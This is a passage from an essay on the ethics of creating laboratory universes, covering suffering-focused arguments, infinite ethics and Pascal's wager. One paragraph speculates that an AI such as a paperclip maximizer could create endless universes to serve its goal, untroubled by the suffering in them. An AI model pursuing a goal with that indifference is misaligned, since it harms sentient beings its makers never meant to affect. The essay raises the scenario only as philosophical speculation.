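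A more serious problem is that intelligent beings could be the majority even if intelligent life rarely evolves. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* gives an example in which the average biosphere produces 10^23 wild animals, and one biosphere in a million produces an interstellar civilization with 10^35 members. That is an average of 10^29 civilized beings per biosphere, a million times the number of animals. For the animals to be the majority, such civilizations would have to arise in fewer than one biosphere in 10^12. If they are more common than that, the balance of happiness and suffering depends mostly on how their members live, which we can't infer from how fish breed. Tomasik expects space colonization to increase suffering, but for separate and more speculative reasons.

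### Creators as parents

The physicist Eduardo Guendelman, who helped develop the theory of universe creation in the 1980s, told Merali that the moral issues did not trouble him. In their conversation, which Tomasik quotes, he compared makers of universes to couples deciding whether to have children, who know that a child's life will hold pain as well as joy.

The comparison between creating a universe and having children is worth taking seriously. Parents can't ask for a child's consent and no life is free of pain, yet few people think it wrong to have children. The comparison is even stronger for parents as a group. People have more than 100 million children a year, and some of them will almost certainly be tortured or murdered. Anyone who thinks one certain victim is enough to rule out creating a universe seems committed to thinking that people should stop having children. Some philosophers,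 such as David Benatar, accept that conclusion, but most people do not.

In the comparison with having children, scale matters less than the kinds of lives created. If one life in a thousand is terrible, the proportion is the same in a city as in a very large universe. A larger population makes it certain that someone will have a terrible life, but that is already certain for humanity as a whole. Parents have some idea of what a child's life will be like, and they can wait until they are able to provide a good one. Someone who made a universe would create whatever species happened to evolve, and most of those animals would have far worse prospects than a human child.

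Parents can also help their children after they are born. The maker of a lab universe would lose contact with it for good, and so would resemble someone who conceives a child and plans to abandon it at birth. This comparison is a little unfair to the maker, because intelligent inhabitants would have parents and societies of their own, though most young fish would have nobody to care for them.

In *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Merali discusses this lack of control with Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg mentions that beings who have suffered in a computer simulation could be compensated by moving them to a pleasant one afterwards. He admits that the idea is borrowed from the concept of heaven, and it raises odd problems, such as which version of a person with Alzheimer's disease to move. Someone who made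 a universe in a particle accelerator could not compensate its inhabitants this way.

Sandberg sees no consensus on whether to create a universe anyway. Some people would refuse if any being might suffer, others would subtract total suffering from total happiness, and others would look at the average. He thinks every such rule has counterexamples. But he argues in favour of creation that intelligent beings tend to change their surroundings to suit themselves, so a universe full of them should become a slightly better place to live than one without any. If he is right, the inhabitants would make many of the improvements that the maker could not. The argument is strongest if members of civilizations come to outnumber wild animals. Still, intelligent beings improve things mainly for themselves, and humans also built factory farms.

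Nobuyuki Sakai, one of the physicists who proposed a magnetic monopole as the seed, told Merali that society should worry about the ethics in the future, but he felt no need to worry yet because a feasible experiment was decades away. His calculations harm nobody, and people may understand the risks better later. But a group that has spent years preparing an experiment will find it harder to give it up than one that has only done the mathematics. Sandberg thinks that many scientists avoid such questions because they have a limited "weirdness budget" and fear that nobody will take them seriously if they exceed it.

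### Lessons from seeding planets

Philosophers have written more about directed panspermia, which would mean sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that complex life would evolve there. O'Brien argues that such a mission could not fulfil creators' duties to their sentient creations, which include giving them "a reasonable chance of flourishing" (quoted in *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*). This objection does not depend on whether happiness outweighs suffering. It is stronger against lab universes, because our descendants might one day reach a seeded planet and help the animals there, but they could never reach a lab universe.

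The case for seeding life applies less well to lab universes. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, argues that life is valuable in itself and may be rare in our galaxy. Earth will remain habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, whereas some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. Humanity might also destroy itself before it can send life elsewhere, which is a reason to act soon. Sivula concludes that we have a duty to spread life unless stronger considerations count against it, and regards the risk of multiplying suffering as a serious objection. A lab universe would preserve no life from Earth, because no organism could enter it. And if inflation is eternal, life presumably exists in infinitely many universes already, so it would not die out if nobody made another.

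Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia. Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that one of them leans towards biocentrism, which values life as such, and the other towards welfarism, which values only how well living beings fare. Both support a pause because seeding may be irreversible, its long-term results are unpredictable, and countries do not coordinate their space technology. All three reasons also apply to lab universes, whose creation would be completely irreversible.

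We would also lose less by waiting to make lab universes than by waiting to settle space. Centauri Dreams reports Soryl and Sandberg's calculation that the expansion of space puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of our reach every year. Makers of universes would face no such loss, at least for a very long time, since the tiny amount of matter they might need will not run out. Even someone who expects new universes to be good on balance could therefore support a long delay.

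### Who would make a universe

A lab universe would be almost useless to its maker. In a passage that Tomasik quotes on his website, Reducing Suffering, Linde jokes that it could serve as a trash compactor but finds hardly any other good reason to make one. Taking energy from it would violate the conservation of energy, and nobody could travel there.

Tomasik expects curiosity and prestige to be enough to motivate people to create universes. The physicist Brian Greene said in a radio interview that he might have "a little trouble resisting" the chance. A commenter on a popular article joked about selling universes for three times the price of naming a star. Tomasik fears that the makers would have led mostly happy lives and never experienced torture, and so would underestimate how bad pain can be. He has the same worry about letting all of humanity vote on the decision, since human lives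 are generally far better than those of other animals.

Tomasik surveyed about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Thirty-seven favoured creating lab universes and 62 opposed it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would put support between about 28 and 47 percent, and Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of humanity. Tomasik does not report the exact question, so it is unclear whether he told people about the suffering or what they thought they were opposing. He calls for more surveys.

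Majority opposition alone might not prevent lab universes, because one willing group would be enough to create one. If ten groups had the means and each independently had a 37 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that all ten would refrain would be about 1 percent. Real groups would influence one another, though, and a law or shared norm could restrain them all.

Artificial agents might have stronger motives than humans to create universes. Tomasik expects many agents smart enough to avoid "wireheading" (seizing control of their own reward signal) to pursue goals about the world, which would include lab universes if they are possible. His example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Turning our whole galaxy into paperclips would produce only a finite number, but if the AI started an endless chain of universes and some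 of their inhabitants made paperclips, the total would be infinite. The AI would not be trying to cause suffering, but the suffering in those universes would not deter it.

An agent that cared only about its own universe would gain nothing from making another and would waste some matter and energy on it. Tomasik suggests that an AI with the present values of the United States military might be like this, since it would aim only to maintain American dominance in our galaxy. But it might also notice that some of the new universes would contain a United States. It could then favour creating them, or oppose creating them because the country would lose its dominance in some. Whether an AI made universes could therefore depend on whether its goals extend beyond our universe, a detail its designers never considered. Tomasik calls all this speculation.

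Tomasik also asks whether an advanced civilization could reduce the number of new universes, since eternal inflation constantly produces them naturally. He has never heard anyone propose a way to do it and doubts it is possible, although he says he doesn't understand the physics well enough to have a strong opinion. Even if it were possible, he expects most civilizations would prefer more universes, with exceptions such as an AI whose goal is to minimize something.

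His other reason is that nothing has optimized our universe for making universes, so production could probably be increased much more than it could be reduced. He compares this to how Earth makes far fewer paperclips than it could. The comparison doesn't quite support him, because people could also easily stop making paperclips. A better reason is that most natural inflation happens in regions no civilization could reach, while making a lab universe requires only a laboratory. Tomasik concludes that advanced civilizations would probably do more harm by adding universes than good by preventing them.

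## Whether more universes would add suffering to an infinite multiverse

If inflation is eternal, infinitely many universes already exist, and infinitely many of them presumably contain suffering. On this basis, Carl Shulman objects, in a passage Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, that there will be infinite suffering and infinite happiness whatever anyone does, and that an action can change only the measure. A measure is a rule for assigning shares or weights to the parts of an infinite collection. Shulman adds that cosmologists have no satisfactory preferred measure, that on various accounts baby universes would leave it unchanged, and that other actions might affect it more.

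### Lab universes beside natural ones

Guth made a related point in his 1997 book. He saw no chance that laboratories could compete with eternal inflation, because it multiplies universes exponentially on time scales as short as 10^-37 seconds, while an advanced civilization takes billions of years to develop. But he left open whether such a civilization might find a more efficient method of creating universes.

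Suppose the number of natural universes grows by a factor of e every 10^-37 seconds. Our universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a family of universes that began when ours did has grown by a factor of e^(4 × 10^54). A lab universe made today could start a family that grows at the same rate, but that family would always be about e^(−4 × 10^54) times the size of the older one. If the lab universe inflated at a lower energy, its family would grow more slowly, and this ratio would shrink towards zero.

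Lab universes could be a tiny share of an infinite collection and still be infinite in number. The people in them would suffer just as much even if natural universes were more common, so Guth's comparison weakens Tomasik's case only if the share is what matters.

The comparison also needs one clock for the whole multiverse, and relativity doesn't supply one. Physicists often count everything that happens before some cutoff time and then move the cutoff later and later, but different clocks give different shares. With the clock used above, universes one second younger than ours would outnumber those of our age by a factor of e^(10^37). A typical observer should then live in a universe about as young as a universe with observers can be, but ours seems older than that, which cosmologists call the youngness paradox. According to a 2011 paper co-written by the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, cutoffs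 of this general kind lead to paradoxes, and some physicists had concluded that time itself must end at the cutoff, a conclusion the paper argues against. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the youngness paradox may be relevant to comparing natural and artificial universes, since both are infinite in number.

A toy model shows how new universes could leave the measure unchanged. Suppose that at each time step, a region suited to life produces three regions like itself and one barren region, while a barren region produces three barren regions and one suited to life. If inflation starts from a single region suited to life, the share of such regions is 75 percent after one step and 50.05 percent after ten. If it starts from a barren region, their share approaches 50 percent from below. The starting point soon makes almost no difference, so a laboratory that set off this process would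 add more universes of both kinds without changing the proportion that contain suffering.

### Squares and bubbles

Tomasik uses two pictures to explore whether "more of everything" means anything. In the first, the multiverse is an infinite checkerboard. If someone slid one side of the board outwards and inserted two new columns, the result would match the old board square for square, so adding universes seems to change nothing.

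The second picture starts with a bubble above every natural number and adds another above every multiple of 25. By Cantor's method of comparing infinite sets, the collection is no larger than before, because in both cases you can number the bubbles 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. But there are now 26 bubbles above the first 25 numbers, and above each later block of 25, so the average has risen from 1 to 1.04 bubbles per number. Tomasik's intuition is that there are now more bubbles.

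That average depends on the order of counting. If the numbers are listed as 25, 1, 50, 2, 75, 3 and so on, alternating multiples of 25 with the rest, every number still appears exactly once, but half the entries have two bubbles and the average is 1.5. If the multiples appear only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average falls to 1. The answer 1.04 looks right because the natural numbers have a usual order, but universes have no agreed order. Tomasik accepts that he might change his mind if counting individual universes turned out to be confused and only measure was real.

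The checkerboard is also misleading because its squares, unlike people, are interchangeable. Suppose there is one person for every integer, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone's welfare rises by one point, everyone is better off, yet the list of welfare levels is the same. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, explain that we therefore can't hold both that a world is better if it is better for everyone and that only the pattern of welfare levels matters. Nearly all the proposals they survey keep the first principle. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to distrust the checkerboard, since two worlds can have the same pattern and still differ in value.

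A defender of Shulman could say instead that lab universes would only repeat lives that already occur elsewhere, and repetition adds nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, answers this with the example of a goldfish that forgets everything within thirty seconds and swims happily around a ring-shaped pool, having the same experiences on every circuit. Stopping the fish would deprive it of something good, however many circuits it had swum. He allows that repeats may be worth somewhat less than the first occurrence, because uniqueness may have value. His example concerns happiness, but it seems even more convincing for pain, since a fish in agony on every circuit would hurt as much on the thousandth as on the first.

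### Four ways to judge the act

The simplest method is to compare the total value of the multiverse with and without the new universes. If only suffering counts, the total is minus infinity either way, so creating them is neutral. But by that reasoning, every finite atrocity is neutral. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem paralysis in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). Schwitzgebel illustrates it with a choice between giving money to charity and burning it to set fire to a neighbour's house and destroy it. If every action has endless good and bad effects, neither choice has a defined total value. Anyone who excuses lab universes because suffering is infinite anyway would also have to excuse the arson, so Shulman's objection needs to rest on measure.

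Value per unit of measure works like an average. If the new universes resemble the old ones, the average stays the same and making them is neutral, as Shulman suggests. If they are bad but less bad than the rest, making them is an improvement. For example, adding a hundred universes worth −5 each to a hundred worth −10 each raises the average to −7.5. Schwitzgebel describes a pessimist who suspects that our region is worse than most and so hopes for a larger cosmos. It is hard to accept that making bad universes is an improvement, because it creates new victims and benefits nobody in the old universes.

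Knutzen, in *Every History*, reaches a conclusion close to Shulman's without choosing a measure. In an infinite universe, every physically possible finite history happens somewhere. If you help a woman called Ayumi, some duplicate of you fails to help a duplicate of her, and the laws of physics fix how often each happens, so your choice can't change the overall pattern of value. Knutzen thinks that moral principles about promoting value should apply to the history we are part of, where Ayumi really is better off, so he doesn't infer that helping is pointless. If that history includes only the region we can observe, a lab universe would lie outside it. But the lab universe's maker would have caused the lives in it, and it would be odd if their being in a separate universe cancelled the maker's responsibility for them.

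A third method adds up value in a region that grows outward from a starting point. If the region takes in two miserable lives for every equally happy one, the total falls without limit. This would let Tomasik use his claim that suffering predominates. But if the same infinite set of lives were rearranged so that the region took in two happy ones for every miserable one, the total would rise without limit. Moving lives without altering any of them could therefore turn a terrible multiverse into a wonderful one. Lab universes add another problem because they separate from ours. A region growing through space would never reach the new universe once its neck had closed, so the method would leave out everyone inside. A region growing through both space and time could enter while the neck was open, and the total might then be minus infinity.

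The last method considers only the difference the act causes. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, defends it in *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*. He imagines an act that creates a universe full of suffering, either beside an identical universe or in an empty world. By the usual arithmetic of infinite sets, the act adds no suffering in the first case and an infinite amount in the second. Vinding finds this implausible because it is "the exact same act".

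Tarsney and Wilkinson give a precise version of this method, which they call Sum of Differences. For each possible life i, subtract its value without the act from its value with the act, counting nonexistence as zero, and add the results:

D = Σ (value of i with the act − value of i without it)

If creating new universes doesn't affect anyone in the existing ones, the existing lives contribute zero to the sum, leaving only the new lives. When only suffering counts and each new victim contributes −1, the sum is −1 − 1 − 1 − ..., which is minus infinity in whatever order the terms are added. This is the result Tomasik wants, and it holds however many universes already exist.

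If happiness counts too, the sum has no defined value. With equal amounts of happiness and suffering, it might be 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which never settles on a value. Adding the same lives in a different order, with two happy lives for each miserable one, makes the total grow forever. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss almost this case, in which an action raises the chance of a baby universe from 50 to 51 percent, and the universe would contain infinitely many lives of both kinds. Their principles don't rank the two options, and they think it plausible that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good.

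Giving suffering extra weight doesn't solve this. Suppose a miserable life counts as −10 and a happy one as 1. Because there are infinitely many happy lives, we can count eleven of them before each miserable one, and the total still rises without limit. Adding up each universe separately doesn't help either, even if most universes are bad overall. As long as each has some independent chance of being good overall, the Borel-Cantelli lemma, which Tomasik uses to derive infinitely many genocides, also implies infinitely many good universes.

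Tomasik's conclusion is therefore secure on the difference method only for someone who thinks happiness can't outweigh suffering, or who relies on a rule such as "never again" that doesn't involve totals. Someone with a milder suffering-focused view needs a way to order the new lives before using his evidence that misery predominates. Tomasik says the case is clearer if the multiverse is finite, since new universes would then increase total suffering. Someone who also counts happiness could then reach a definite verdict too. For example, a million new universes with an average value of −3 would make things worse by three million. The Center on Long-Term Risk asks whether we should reason as though everything were finite and assume that the conclusions carry over. Doing so would restore much of Tomasik's case, but no one has yet shown that the assumption is safe.

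Tomasik also sees a practical use for Shulman's view. People who want more copies of themselves or other things they value might be tempted to make universes, so he might prefer that people who aren't focused on suffering believe extra universes don't matter. The view could have the opposite effect on undecided people, because accepting it also removes one reason to object when someone else makes a universe.

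Tomasik mentions that lab universes may also deserve less priority because other actions could be more efficient, since our near copies throughout the multiverse would take them too. On some theories of rational choice, deciding to prevent suffering here counts as deciding for all those copies, and so affects a share of the whole multiverse. Vinding replies that the copies also decide whether to make universes, so this should not change the comparison. That seems right if we count the lives each decision affects, but if we count shares of the multiverse, all the copies might make universes without changing those shares.

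### Tiny chances of infinite harm

Lab universes are improbable, but on a view that assigns them a value of minus infinity, even a tiny chance of creating them outweighs every finite concern, as in Pascal's wager. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that a theory that adds up value impartially should accept this whenever it can compare the infinite outcomes. If it can't, even a tiny chance of those outcomes makes the expected value impossible to calculate. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone is 99.99 percent sure that an action has value k but allows a 0.01 percent chance that its good and bad effects are both infinite. Its expected value is 0.9999k + 0.0001(∞ − ∞), which is undefined. He recommends discounting distant effects or limiting which ones we consider, although he doubts that any such rule will be elegant or fully intuitive.

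In 2008 Tomasik was willing to follow such calculations a long way. He told the Hoover Hog that he liked the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of utilitarianism as "Shut up and multiply". After about a year of looking for flaws in Pascal's wager, he had decided to try becoming a Christian. When the interviewer raised "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger uses a tiny chance of some enormous harm to extract money, Tomasik replied that if an accurate assessment of the probabilities favoured handing over five dollars, "so be it". He did set some limits. Finite computing power forces anyone to ignore some possibilities, and he gave more credence to ideas that people had thought of than to arbitrary hypotheses.

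Possible infinite outcomes can also favor opposite choices. In Vinding's example, making a cup of coffee strong might somehow cause infinite harm, but so might making it weak, and we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Bostrom doubts that such chances would ever cancel exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond", and if they don't, the slightest hunch could justify any finite sacrifice. Vinding answers that people can't distinguish probabilities that finely. He would also ignore any probability smaller than his doubt about the practice of assigning probabilities, and suggests giving expected value only limited weight in moral decisions, perhaps 40 percent.

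The opposing possibilities are more concrete for lab universes. If humanity survives, it might make universes, but it might also find a way to slow their natural production or take the place of a worse civilization. Vinding thinks it is unclear which effect would be larger and concludes that people should study the question before acting on it. Bostrom expects infinite stakes in general to support roughly the same actions as common-sense morality, since ending world hunger seems more likely than genocide to help humanity survive and use infinitely powerful technologies well. But he is thinking of infinite goods, and his argument is less reassuring to someone who counts only suffering, because those technologies might include ways of making universes.

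Vinding goes further than Tomasik and suggests that "universe anti-natalism", the effort to avoid or minimize the creation of universes, might be the most important cause. He considers it the most plausible way to affect infinite value. He finds influencing a civilization that lasts forever much less plausible, because a chance of extinction every year makes eventual extinction almost certain. That reasoning fails if the annual risk falls quickly enough. If it were 1 percent this year and halved every year afterwards, the total risk would stay below 2 percent. But Vinding also doubts that any civilization could last forever because the universe is expanding and the stars will die.

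Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid many of these problems, but Tarsney and Wilkinson think it has serious drawbacks. One is that a large risk can be divided into many small ones. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in a million, and a particle accelerator produces ten million collisions, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of making a universe. We would ignore every collision, although the chance that at least one of them makes a universe is about 63 percent. To avoid this, we would have to apply the rule to the whole series of experiments, and perhaps to everything our descendants might ever try. We would then need to estimate the chance that anyone ever makes a universe, which Tomasik describes only as "small but non-negligible".
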